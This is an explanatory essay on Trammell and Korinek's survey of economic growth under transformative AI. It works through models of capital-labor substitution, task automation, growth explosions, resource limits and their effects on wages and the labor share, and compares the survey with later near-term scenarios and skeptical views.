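# Trammell and Korinek's "Economic Growth under Transformative AI"

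## What is the survey, and what economics does it rest on?

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek (2020), surveys economic models of very advanced artificial intelligence. The models come from separate papers with separate notation. Trammell and Korinek rewrite them in one framework, simplifying some of them. They then work out what each model implies for output growth, wage growth and the labor share, which is the fraction of total output that goes to wages.

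When Trammell and Korinek started the survey, Trammell was a graduate student in economics at Oxford and a research associate at its Global Priorities Institute. He held both positions when he discussed the paper on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, 2021). He is now a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and a research scholar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab (Epoch AI, *Phil Trammell*). Korinek is a professor at the University of Virginia who worked on financial crises until 2015 and then turned to AI (Cole 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). He is on leave to lead research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has a large stake in the subject. The September 2025 revision still listed only academic affiliations for him.

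Trammell and Korinek assign no probabilities. In a footnote to the 2023 version, they refer readers who want one to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave about a 50% chance that growth would speed up at least tenfold if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives this century. AGI means AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as a skilled human. Trammell and Korinek do make some judgments about likelihood, though. In the conclusion of the same version, they say the most likely transformative scenario in the long run is that AI will outsmart everyone.

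Trammell and Korinek also study where an economy ends up and mostly ignore how it gets there. Because their models generally assume that everyone has a job, they suggest interpreting a collapse in a model's wages as mass unemployment in the real world. Korinek has since studied the transition with Jones and other colleagues. Their *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) models the years 2026 to 2030, with displaced workers searching for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. For a reader interested in the next few years, that paper is a better starting point than the survey. The survey also has little on inequality between workers, or on the danger that AI might destroy humanity or take control from it. Standard growth models have no obvious mechanism for that danger.

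### From a catalogue to an argument

"Economic Growth under Transformative AI" first appeared in October 2020 as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute. Its subtitle began "A guide to the vast range of possibilities", and Trammell and Korinek wrote it for anyone comfortable with a moderate amount of mathematical notation. They continued to edit it, and GovAI, a research center on AI governance, hosts a copy with the 2020 cover and text from February 2023. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which circulates working papers by American economists, issued a new version in October 2023. Trammell and Korinek rewrote that version in September 2025, cutting it by about half, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published the survey in 2026.

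The 2023 version is a catalogue that ends with a table of 25 scenarios, including one in which AI shrinks the economy by discouraging saving and one in which it slows invention by making inventions too easy to copy. The 2025 table has twelve rows, which the authors group by whether AI automates production, research and development (R&D), or both. They dropped most of the explanations of basic economics and now refer readers who need them to the older version.

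The 2023 and 2025 abstracts differ in length and confidence. In the first, Trammell and Korinek wrote that automating production "typically" speeds up growth and lowers the labor share, that automating research speeds growth further, and that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. In the second, they were firmer about production and more guarded about research. They wrote that fully automating production alone would "robustly" and dramatically raise growth and cut the labor share, while automating R&D would hasten the change but "may not produce it in isolation".

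Trammell and Korinek's conclusions are firmer in 2025 than in 2023 partly because they address a narrower question. In 2023, they counted AI as transformative if it broke one or both of two long-standing regularities of industrial economies. In 2025, they defined it as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor that capital can drive growth on its own. This definition almost implies fast growth. It remains uncertain whether any AI will meet the definition, and how much growth would accelerate if one did.

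The journal article is 23 pages long. The abstract on the NBER page that now cites it makes the same claims as the September 2025 version, with a few words changed. It now describes wages as "the product of" exploding output and a plummeting labor share, where the earlier version used "multiplying".

### The Kaldor Facts

Nicholas Kaldor described the two regularities in 1957, using British and American data from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. Output per person grows at a roughly constant rate when averaged over long periods, and the labor share stays roughly constant too. Later economists found the same pattern in other industrial countries and in later decades. Economists came to expect any respectable growth model to reproduce these Kaldor Facts. Trammell and Korinek think this expectation, more than any theoretical result, explains why most of the profession paid so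 little attention to faster growth.

American output per person has grown at a nearly constant rate since 1820. The growth rate of world output per person has risen since 1500, as one country after another industrialized. Trammell and Korinek put the global growth rate near zero before the Industrial Revolution and at over two percent a year after it. The labor share shows no such clear trend in the distant past, and it is hard to estimate for that period.

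In 2023 Trammell and Korinek cautioned that neither chart is a reliable guide to the coming decades. Their point was that constant growth is "not a fact of nature". In 2025 they put it a little more boldly, calling steady exponential growth "a recent historical anomaly". The record supports the fairly modest conclusion that the growth rate has changed before, so a forecast cannot treat its constancy as a law. It gives no reason to expect AI in particular to change the rate again, so that part of the case has to come from the models.

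### Who gets paid what

The basic model has one good, Y, which can stand for GDP. Capital, K (machines, buildings, computers), and labor, L, produce it. Two more variables represent technology.

Y = F(AK, BL)

Doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of machines, so economists call growth in A capital-augmenting. Doubling B has the same effect as doubling the number of workers, so they call growth in B labor-augmenting. The names refer to the effect in the equation, not to the object that improved. For example, a program that lets one accountant do the work of two is labor-augmenting because it raises B.

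Trammell and Korinek assume constant returns to scale, so doubling both capital and labor doubles output. They also assume competitive markets, where each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. If a firm paid a worker less than this, a rival would hire her away, and if it paid her more, it would lose money by keeping her. The wage is therefore the derivative of output, Y, with respect to labor, L, and the labor share is the wage times L, divided by Y. Under constant returns these payments add up to total output, so owners of capital get whatever workers do not. Capital's share has long been about a third in the developed world.

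The pay rule does not work for research. Once someone has found an idea, everyone can use it indefinitely, and if inventors received everything their ideas add to later output, the payments would exceed what the economy produces. Trammell and Korinek cite William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating firms capture only about 2% of the value they create. Models in which people or machines produce technology therefore need extra assumptions to define wages and the labor share, while models in which technology simply arrives do not.

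### How easily machines can stand in for people

Most of the survey's results depend on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the relative use of an input rises when its relative price falls by one percent. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people buy them one to one, however cheap left shoes become. Two goods have an infinite elasticity if they are so alike that buyers take only the cheaper one.

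Food lies in between, near the low end. When food was scarce, people spent a large part of their income on it because it had few substitutes. As it became plentiful, its price fell so far that its share of spending shrank. With an elasticity of one half, for example, 1% more food lowers its relative price by 2%, so sellers earn less in total. Factory goods, by contrast, were good substitutes for handmade ones, so when the Industrial Revolution made them abundant, people spent a larger share of their income on them.

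The same logic applies to capital and labor. When the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, the input that becomes more abundant loses income share to the scarcer one, and when it is above one, the more abundant input gains share. Trammell and Korinek mostly express this elasticity as the substitution parameter ρ = (elasticity − 1)/elasticity.

| Elasticity | ρ | Name | Capital's share as capital piles up |
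|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | gross complements | falls toward zero |
| 1 | 0 | Cobb-Douglas | stays constant |
| 2 | 0.5 | gross substitutes | rises toward one |
| infinite | 1 | perfect substitutes | rises toward one |

If the elasticity is constant, the production function takes the form Y = [(AK)^ρ + (BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ), or, when ρ is zero, the Cobb-Douglas form Y = (AK)^a (BL)^(1−a), where a is capital's share. In 2023, Trammell and Korinek reported that estimates of ρ's current value were "substantially negative". In 2025, citing a review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, they said only that the elasticity is no greater than one. Either way, capital and labor are complements at present, so a machine is not worth much without someone to run it.

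### Why growth has needed labor-augmenting technology

For example, if ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = (AK × BL)/(AK + BL). With 100 units each of effective capital and effective labor, output is 50 and workers get half of it. If more machines raise effective capital to 900, output rises to 90 and workers get 90% of it. However many machines are added, output never reaches 100, the amount of effective labor. Better machines can't raise that limit either, because increasing A, like adding machines, only increases AK.

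Raising B does raise the ceiling on output. With effective labor at 200, the ceiling is 200. If effective capital also grows to 200, output is 100, twice its starting level, and workers still get half. This kind of growth can continue indefinitely while both Kaldor Facts hold. Hirofumi Uzawa showed in 1961 that, in this framework, long-run growth in output per person and wages requires labor-augmenting progress. Trammell and Korinek put the pace of that progress in the developed world at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

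Suppose people save a fraction s of output and turn it into capital. Capital keeps up with effective labor only if s times A is at least the growth rate of B. Otherwise, labor is plentiful, output is roughly AK, and the economy grows at the rate sA, as fast as machines can produce more machines. Something similar happens when the elasticity is above one, because capital alone can then sustain growth. Economists had a good reason to set that case aside, because the labor share would fall toward zero, which has not happened in the industrial record.

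### Two types of growth explosion

Past that point the models can produce growth that keeps accelerating, which Trammell and Korinek classify using a scheme from Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In a Type I growth explosion the growth rate rises without bound, but output is finite at every date. For example, if robots doubled in number in the first year, tripled in the second, quadrupled in the third and so on, each original robot would become about 40 million after ten years, compared with about a thousand if they had doubled every year. The total would keep growing faster, but it would still be finite in every later year. The 2025 revision includes one form of this, double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

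In a Type II growth explosion, output would reach infinity at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a technology whose growth rate equals its own level. If it doubles in the first period, it then grows twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half a period and the one after that a quarter. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 2. Ten doublings are complete by time 1.998. If technology begins at one half, its level at time t is 1/(2 − t), which rises without limit as t approaches 2. This curve is a hyperbola, so in 2025 Trammell and Korinek call this hyperbolic growth.

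In the Global Priorities Institute version, Trammell and Korinek say that basic physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth. Economists still model growth as a steady 2% a year because that fits for a century or two, so the common objection that a model with a singularity must be wrong would count against ordinary growth models too. Trammell and Korinek mean the explosions in the same way, as paths an economy might follow until land, energy or something else gets in the way. The classification doesn't cover how long that would take, but the duration is important. A Type I path that lasts fifty years could transform the world far more than a Type II path that stalls after five.

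### Where AI enters the models

The most obvious way to put AI into Y = F(AK, BL) is to treat it as better capital and raise A. The calculation above shows that, as long as machines and people are complements, raising A increases output only up to a limit set by labor, and it increases the labor share, which is the opposite of what most people fear from AI. The other models therefore change something more basic than A.

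One option is to raise ρ, so that capital becomes a substitute for labor and can drive growth by accumulating. Another is to split production into many tasks and let machines take over more of them. Surprisingly, as long as some tasks still need people, automating the others works like labor-augmenting technology, because workers move into the remaining tasks and more of each gets done. Task models are also well suited to studying whether new work for humans appears as fast as old work disappears.

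In all of these models, technology improves at a rate that the modeler assumes. The remaining option is to let AI produce the ideas that improve technology. Research then uses capital alongside human researchers or in place of them. This creates a feedback loop in which better technology raises output, part of the output becomes more machines, and those machines are used for further research. Trammell and Korinek say this capital can "self-improve", whereas capital in the production models can only "self-replicate".

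## How fast would growth be if machines could do the work of production?

As long as machines need people to run them, growth settles at the slower of sA, the rate at which machines can produce more machines, and the growth rate of B, labor-augmenting technology. For example, suppose people save 25% of output (s = 0.25), A is 0.4 and B grows at 2% a year. The economy could add machines at 10% a year, but it lacks the effective labor to use them, so output grows at 2%. If AI doubles A, output rises for a while and then growth returns to 2%.

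Trammell and Korinek, following a 2021 paper by William Nordhaus, show that once capital and labor become gross substitutes, growth settles at the faster of the two rates instead. In the example, growth rises from 2% to 10%, although the machines are no more productive and nobody saves more. The increase depends on the gap between the two rates, so if sA were only 3%, growth would rise from 2% to 3%.

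### Machines that make machines

The simplest case is perfect substitution, where output is Y = AK + BL. As machines accumulate, the labor term becomes negligible and output approaches AK. If A is 0.4, 100 machines produce 40 units of output a year. People consume 30 and turn 10 into new machines, so the next year 110 machines produce 44 units. Each new machine is as useful as the last because it doesn't need a worker. At this rate, the economy doubles about every seven years without any new technology.

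This calculation leaves out wear and tear. If 5% of machines wore out each year, growth would be 5% instead of 10%. The value of A matters just as much, and estimates of it could differ a great deal. In AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder uses the US government's records of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. At a saving rate of 25%, that would require an A of about 4, ten times the value in the example.

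If A also keeps rising, so does the growth rate, which makes this a Type I explosion. The explosion can be slow. With A growing at 2% a year, growth of 10% becomes about 12% after ten years and 20% after 35. But A might well rise faster, because inventors would have a new reason to work on it. Trammell and Korinek point out that once labor no longer limits output, improving machines usually pays better than improving workers.

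The interest rate would rise with A, and people who expected to be much richer later might save less and spend more now. Trammell and Korinek show that, under the usual assumptions about preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the explosion. The exception is a population that becomes less and less willing to postpone consumption as it gets richer.

The 2023 version also covers a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in which better robots eventually reduce output. The young save half their wages and the old spend everything they have, so when robots lower wages, the young invest less. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live off capital currently save more than people who live off wages, so in practice shifting income from wages to capital would probably speed up growth.

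A more serious obstacle is that people may still be needed to make the robots. Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray study an economy where robots can replace workers in making ordinary goods but are worse at making robots. If robot factories depend on people, robots raise the limit on output without removing it. Growth can continue indefinitely only if adding one robot to a robot factory with plenty of equipment yields more than one further robot. If a robot does half as much of this work as a person, an extra worker would have to add more than two robots to the factory's output. So automating most of the economy may not be enough for indefinite growth if robot production isn't automated too.

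### Robots that are possible but too expensive

Fast growth does not require a sudden advance in AI. Robin Hanson argued this in 2001 with a model in which robots can already do everything people do but cost too much, so firms buy ordinary equipment instead. The equipment makes workers more productive, which raises their wages, and eventually a robot costs less than the worker it would replace.

In Trammell and Korinek's simplified version, firms start building robots when capital per worker exceeds the price of a robot multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is capital's share of output. If that share is one third, the factor is one half, so when a robot that can do one person's job costs $1 million, the threshold is $500,000 of capital per worker. An economy that has $250,000 per worker and adds 2% a year reaches that threshold in 35 years, even if robots never become cheaper. If the price of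 a robot falls to $500,000, the threshold falls to the $250,000 per worker that the economy already has.

Hanson estimated the size of the jump with a fuller model and roughly realistic parameters. In his model, output grows at 4.3% a year before firms use robots and at 45% afterwards. He assumed that the cost of effective capital halves every two years, meant as a cautious version of Moore's law, the long-run tendency of computing costs to halve every 18 to 24 months. That alone is an improvement of about 41% a year, so the assumption accounts for much of the result. Robots also need motors, metal and energy, which have not become cheaper at anything like that rate, so the threshold is more believable than the 45% growth rate.

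Trammell and Korinek conclude that a period of rapid growth will probably come eventually, whether or not economic data suggest that it is close. This conclusion assumes that machines that can do all work can be built at some finite cost, and that wages will keep rising until the machines are worth building.

### Automating one task at a time

So far machines either replace labor or they don't. In reality they have taken over some tasks and left others. Joseph Zeira proposed a model of this in 1998, and Aghion, Jones and Jones later extended it. Production consists of many equally important tasks that are gross complements, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. Machines can do a share b of them. People can do all of them, but as long as machines are plentiful, people work only on the remaining share, 1 − b. Output is then

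Y = [b^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−b)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

With ρ = −1, this becomes Y = 1/[b²/K + (1−b)²/L]. The table applies it to an economy with 900 machines and 100 workers.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Limit on output if machines were unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 400 |
| 75% | 800 | 1,600 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1,000 | none |

Raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 75% halves the tasks that need people. Each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and only half as many tasks hold output back, so the limit quadruples. Quadrupling the number of workers would raise the limit by the same amount, so partial automation acts like labor-augmenting technology even though it is the machines that improve.

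It also explains how growth could stay steady through centuries of automation. If inventors automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and saving provides enough machines, output per person grows at a constant rate. With ρ = −1, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output per person grow 2% a year. Trammell and Korinek mention the view that such automation is the labor-augmenting progress economists have measured since the Industrial Revolution. On that view, AI might only continue the trend, and would speed up growth only if it sped up automation.

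The model changes in the last two rows. At 90%, machines are spread over so many tasks that each automated task gets as many machines as each remaining task gets workers. Adding a machine now raises output as much as adding a worker, and output is 900 + 100. Making the last 10% of tasks automatable doesn't raise output today, but it removes the limit on what future machines can produce. From then on, growth depends on how quickly the economy can add machines. Korinek and Donghyun Suh showed that this kind of growth can start before machines can do every task, provided that automation keeps outpacing the supply of machines.

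Partial automation can also cause a burst of very fast growth. Raising the share of tasks automated from 50% to 75% in five years, with the machines already in place, would raise output by 17% a year. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports an even stronger effect in GATE, its simulation model of AI and the economy. Growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, though exceeding 30% a year requires automating about 50 to 70% of them. In the simple task model, such a burst ends when automation stops.

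Economists who doubt that growth will explode tend to emphasize the tasks that machines still cannot do, which Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call "weak links". Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks their paper offers a reasonable way to measure how much automation contributed to past growth, but doubts that it will persuade AI optimists, because nothing in the model is specific to AI. He has a point, since weak links slow growth for as long as machines cannot do them, and the two camps disagree mainly about how long that will be.

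### What if there is always new work?

The task model above has a fixed list of tasks, but technology has also created new ones, such as web development and data science. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo built a model in which new tasks, at which people are more productive, appear as fast as machines take over old ones. The share of tasks that need people then stays constant, and growth stays steady.

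In their model, profit incentives also tend to keep the two processes in balance. If inventors automate too much, there aren't enough machines to do all the automated tasks, so inventing further automation stops being profitable. If inventors create too many new tasks for people, automating those tasks becomes more profitable. But if automation becomes easy enough compared with inventing new tasks, the share of tasks done by people falls.

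Trammell and Korinek accept part of the objection. They say that anyone who extrapolates from O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks in each occupation, may badly underestimate how far away transformative AI is, because the database can't list work that doesn't exist yet. But they argue that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines with all of these abilities could do any new task that a person could.

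This answers the claim that new tasks will always keep human labor necessary. It doesn't establish when full automation would happen, because new tasks could still delay it for a long time. It also leaves out work that customers value because a human does it. A machine may copy everything a priest or an athlete does without providing what people pay for.

### Will land and energy run out?

Another common objection is that natural resources will stop growth no matter what machines can do. Trammell and Korinek address this by adding a fixed factor, which they call land. The more easily other inputs can replace land, the less it limits growth.

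Trammell and Korinek focus on the Cobb-Douglas case, in which land always receives the same share of output. Long-run output growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of output that goes to inputs that cannot accumulate. Today those inputs are land and labor. If capital's share is 33%, theirs is 67%, and technology growth of 1% a year produces output growth of about 1.5%. If machines replace labor and land's share is 5%, capital's share becomes 95%, and the same technology growth produces output growth of 20% a year.

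The difference comes from reinvestment. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, and investing part of that output eventually raises the capital stock by 1%. With a capital share of 95%, the extra capital raises output by another 0.95%, which leads to more capital, and so on. The total gain in output is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20%, compared with 1.5% when the capital share is one third. So a fixed factor rules out the Type I explosion but still allows very fast exponential growth.

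The 20% figure is sensitive to land's share. If that share were 10% instead of 5%, growth would be 10%, and if it were 20%, growth would be 5%. Growth would also take a very long time to approach 20%. If capital initially grew at 10% a year, the same equations imply that, with constant saving and no wear and tear, its growth rate would take about 110 years to reach 15%. For the first few decades, growth would depend mainly on how many machines the economy can build from its savings.

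If land is a gross complement to everything else, growth eventually stops as output approaches a limit set by land, and landowners end up with almost all income. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, and this share is not rising appreciably. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Rare-earth metals are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them.

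The low income share is weaker evidence than it looks, because a complementary resource earns little while it is plentiful and becomes expensive only when it is scarce. Food did the reverse, becoming cheap as it became plentiful. In the version by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, land starts with a low share of income and ends with nearly all of it. The energy figure is better evidence, but how soon energy use would reach the limit depends on how fast the economy grows. If energy use grew as fast as output, a 5,000-fold increase would take about 430 years at 2% a year, 89 years at 10% and 23 years at Hanson's 45%. Resources therefore don't prevent a large acceleration, though they could end a very fast one within a lifetime.

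### Is rapid growth close?

Nordhaus looked for signs that growth had begun to accelerate. He reasoned that if machines were becoming good enough substitutes for labor to drive growth, both the growth rate and capital's share of income should be rising. He also considered whether consumers were shifting their spending toward goods that computers produce, which should raise the share of income spent on them. Trammell and Korinek report that he concluded that, on balance, the evidence as of 2020 did not support either kind of acceleration.

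That was before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about current AI. A more basic limitation is that Nordhaus's tests could confirm that a jump in growth was under way but could not give much warning of it. In Hanson's model, growth and capital's share look normal until robots become cheap enough, and then growth jumps.

The history of computing is a better reason for caution. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. One would expect this if computing and human work were complements. Great progress in one input can thus leave growth almost unchanged, but this history can't be used to predict what happens when computers no longer need the human work.

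The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, while saying that the uncertainty is enormous and that this isn't a forecast. They are not skeptical about AI itself, and expect its capabilities to keep growing explosively. They also agree that a standard textbook model can produce an explosion. Their objection is that such models rely on assumptions that probably won't all hold in practice:

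- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that get automated.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first is the main uncertainty in the task model. Trammell and Korinek's models assume the third holds, since whatever people save automatically becomes machines and somebody always buys the output. The fifth is not strictly necessary, since growth reaches 10% without technological progress in the example at the start of this section. Automated research could still affect whether full automation arrives within 15 years, the period Moll and Imas have in mind.

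They also recommend thinking about how rich people will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. Doubling income in that time takes growth of 4.7% a year, while 10% would more than quadruple it. This is a useful check on careless predictions. But people's sense of what is plausible comes from a world that grows at 2%, so it can't show whether growth is about to change.

Moll has bet on his view against the philosopher William MacAskill. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll pays $40,000 if, in any quarter through 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. Moll expects to profit at these odds if he thinks the chance is below 20%, so accepting them implies a weaker claim than "extremely unlikely". The bet also uses a higher growth threshold and a shorter period than the essay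 does. Of the scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, only the extreme one reaches such a rate, with growth of 15% a year by 2030.

There seems to be no published reply to Moll and Imas, though Binder's estimate and Epoch AI's simulations point to the opposite conclusion. Most of Moll and Imas's argument doesn't conflict with the survey, because Trammell and Korinek ask what follows from transformative AI, not when it will arrive. Moll and Imas explicitly leave aside what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100.

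Unlike the first, their second assumption could fail permanently. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move toward what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value of a good or service is that a human provided it. Suppose this sector took 70% of spending and grew at 1% a year, while the automated 30% grew at 20%. GDP would grow at less than 7%, and growth would slow further as the relational sector's share increased. In a discussion of scarcity with Imas and Trammell, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned whether people serving other people could ever make up a large part of an economy in which machines can do any physical work.

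Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build more machines without human labor, but producing consumer goods still requires people working alongside machines. The stock of machines then grows rapidly, while consumption grows only as fast as labor-augmenting technology allows. They set this possibility aside and focus on machines that can replace labor throughout the economy. Their prediction of much faster growth therefore depends on consumers accepting machine-made substitutes for most of what they buy.

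## What would happen to wages, labor's share and human welfare?

When capital and labor are gross substitutes, labor's share of income falls toward zero as machines accumulate. Wages can still rise, because they depend on total output as well as labor's share of it. Suppose ρ = 0.5 and the economy has 16 units of effective capital and 36 of effective labor. Output is (√16 + √36)² = 100, and workers receive 60% of it, or 60. If effective capital grows to 8,836 while effective labor stays at 36, output rises to 10,000 and labor's share falls to 6%. Workers now receive 600, so the average wage is ten times higher.

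Wages rise because the machines still complement workers a little, though less as ρ approaches one. The table shows the effect of the same 100-fold rise in output at different elasticities.

| Elasticity | ρ | Labor share (from 60%) | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 38% | 63 times as high |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6% | 10 times as high |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1% | 1.6 times as high |
| infinite | 1 | 0.6% | unchanged |

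If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, each worker adds B, the level of labor-augmenting technology, to output regardless of how many machines there are. Wages therefore grow only as fast as B. That would be 2% a year if B kept growing at its historical pace, but inventors would have little reason to keep improving B once improving machines paid better.

Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. Immigrants with the same mix of skills as the existing population don't change wages once the economy has built the equipment they need. If their skills differ, existing workers gain as a group, although those who compete most directly with the immigrants may lose.

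### How wages could fall

The comparison with immigrants assumes that capital and labor are the only inputs. If land is also an input and its supply is fixed, each machine adds less to output as more machines share the land. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, each worker also adds less, and wages fall toward zero when all progress is capital-augmenting.

Wages can fall slowly. If land receives 5% of income, the survey's wage formula implies that a 100-fold rise in output lowers wages by about 21%. If land receives 20%, they fall by about 68%. Wages still rise if ρ is smaller than the share of income going to inputs other than land. With a land share of 5% and ρ = 0.5, the same growth in output raises wages almost ninefold, so land lowers wages only if machines are very close substitutes for people. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, where land is a gross complement to everything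 else, wages fall to zero.

Wages can also fall when land is plentiful, through what Trammell and Korinek call labor-depleting technology. In their example, investors can buy either robots that work alone or equipment that makes workers more productive. Once robots are efficient enough to attract investment, each further improvement draws capital away from equipment. A farm owner might, for instance, buy a robot that farms alone instead of a new tractor, leaving the farmworker with an old tractor.

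Here A measures the efficiency of robots, and α is equipment's share of income in the part of the economy that employs people. Wages rise only if B grows faster than α/(1 − α) times the growth rate of A. With α = 1/3, B has to grow more than half as fast as A. If A grew at 10% a year, B would have to grow at over 5%, more than twice its historical pace. If B stayed fixed, doubling A would reduce equipment per worker by 65% and wages by 29%.

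### Wages that rise and then fall

In the task model, automation first raises wages and can then lower them. The table uses the earlier example of an economy with 900 machines, 100 workers and ρ = −1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Labor share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 360 | 90% | 3.2 |
| 75% | 800 | 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10% | 1 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 1 |

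At first each worker becomes more valuable, but by the time machines can do 90% of tasks, a worker adds no more to output than a machine does. More machines would raise the peak wage but not the final one. With 9,900 machines, the wage would be about 30 when machines could do 90% of tasks, but it would still fall to 1 when they could do everything.

Korinek and Suh fitted a similar model to economic data and found the same pattern, in which wages rise, then fall, and stagnate at a low level once machines can do every task. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust, since automating a few more tasks today acts like labor-augmenting technology. They are less sure about the fall, because it depends on how the transition to full automation unfolds.

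They also warn that today's data can't determine the final wage, because economists don't observe A and B directly. For example, suppose ρ = −1, so that labor enters the production function as 1/(BL). Doubling both B and the weight on this term gives 2/(2BL), which still equals 1/(BL), so the two versions fit today's data equally well. But once capital and labor are perfect substitutes, the wage is B in the original version and 4B in the other. Korinek and Suh show that wages could collapse after a long rise, but the low level they calculate is therefore much less certain.

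### What could keep labor's share above zero?

In Mookherjee and Ray's model, if making robots still requires people, human work becomes the scarce input and labor's share approaches 100%, but wages stagnate because output stops growing. If robots become good enough at making robots, growth continues, but labor's share falls to zero and wages settle at a lower level.

Another exception is an economy where people are needed only to make consumer goods, and the elasticity between workers and machines in that work is exactly one. If the stock of machines grows at 10% a year and capital receives a third of the income from consumer goods, consumption and wages grow at 3.3% a year and workers keep the other two thirds. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it relies on that exact elasticity. If the elasticity is slightly higher, the labor share eventually falls to zero, though it can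 fall slowly. With an elasticity of 1.1, workers still receive 38% of income after output has risen 100-fold, as the first table shows.

People may also keep paying for human services. In work that the paper cites, Korinek suggests childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and human oversight of AI's values. Trammell and Korinek point out that total spending on horses and sailboats has not approached zero, although motor vehicles and motorboats have mostly replaced them. This is a reason to expect that wages won't vanish, but labor's share stays above zero only if spending on human services grows as fast as the economy. The comparison with horses offers limited reassurance, because the number of working horses fell sharply.

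Pascual Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, gives human services a smaller role in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He considers an economy where AI can do any work given enough computing power, and where computing power grows without limit. He assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if an AI version of the world's best therapists were always available.

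Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality. Growth requires ever more bottleneck work, and a fixed number of people would hold the economy back, so machines eventually do it. Comparative advantage, the principle that each side gains by specializing in what it does relatively best, therefore doesn't reserve any bottleneck work for people, though they may still do some of it alongside machines.

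Some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that firms may never automate much of today's work because it isn't important enough. This would protect jobs more than wages, because in his model a worker can't earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace her, and firms leave a task to people only when people cost less than the compute.

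Restrepo still concludes that average wages would end up above their level before AGI, even though the labor share falls to zero. The share could take a long time to reach zero. At the low end of his estimates for the human brain, eight billion people together have about 8,000 times the processing power of all today's computers, so compute would have to double 13 times to match them. His model has no fixed factor, such as land or energy. If one became scarce, wages could fall, as they do in the survey.

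### The years to 2030

In the near term, the labor share could fall substantially with little change in total wages, as Korinek and colleagues show in scenarios for 2026 to 2030, to which they assign no probabilities. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs). The scenarios differ in how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them. By 2030, AI has changed 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one.

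| Outcome in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labor income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, and workers receive about 45% of it. Their total income is then about 60% of what GDP would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). This is barely different from what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital. Wages are 11.5% lower than without AI in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs. Rapid progress in robotics, which the model leaves out, could reduce the gains in those other jobs.

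The wage results also depend on how easily the economy can add capital. When Korinek and colleagues vary this in the extreme scenario, the effect on the average wage ranges from a 9% loss to a 30% gain. Workers can fare worse when the technology is less productive. If AI raises productivity only as much as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, and capital is hard to add, GDP rises by 7.2% while workers lose income worth 4.3% of GDP.

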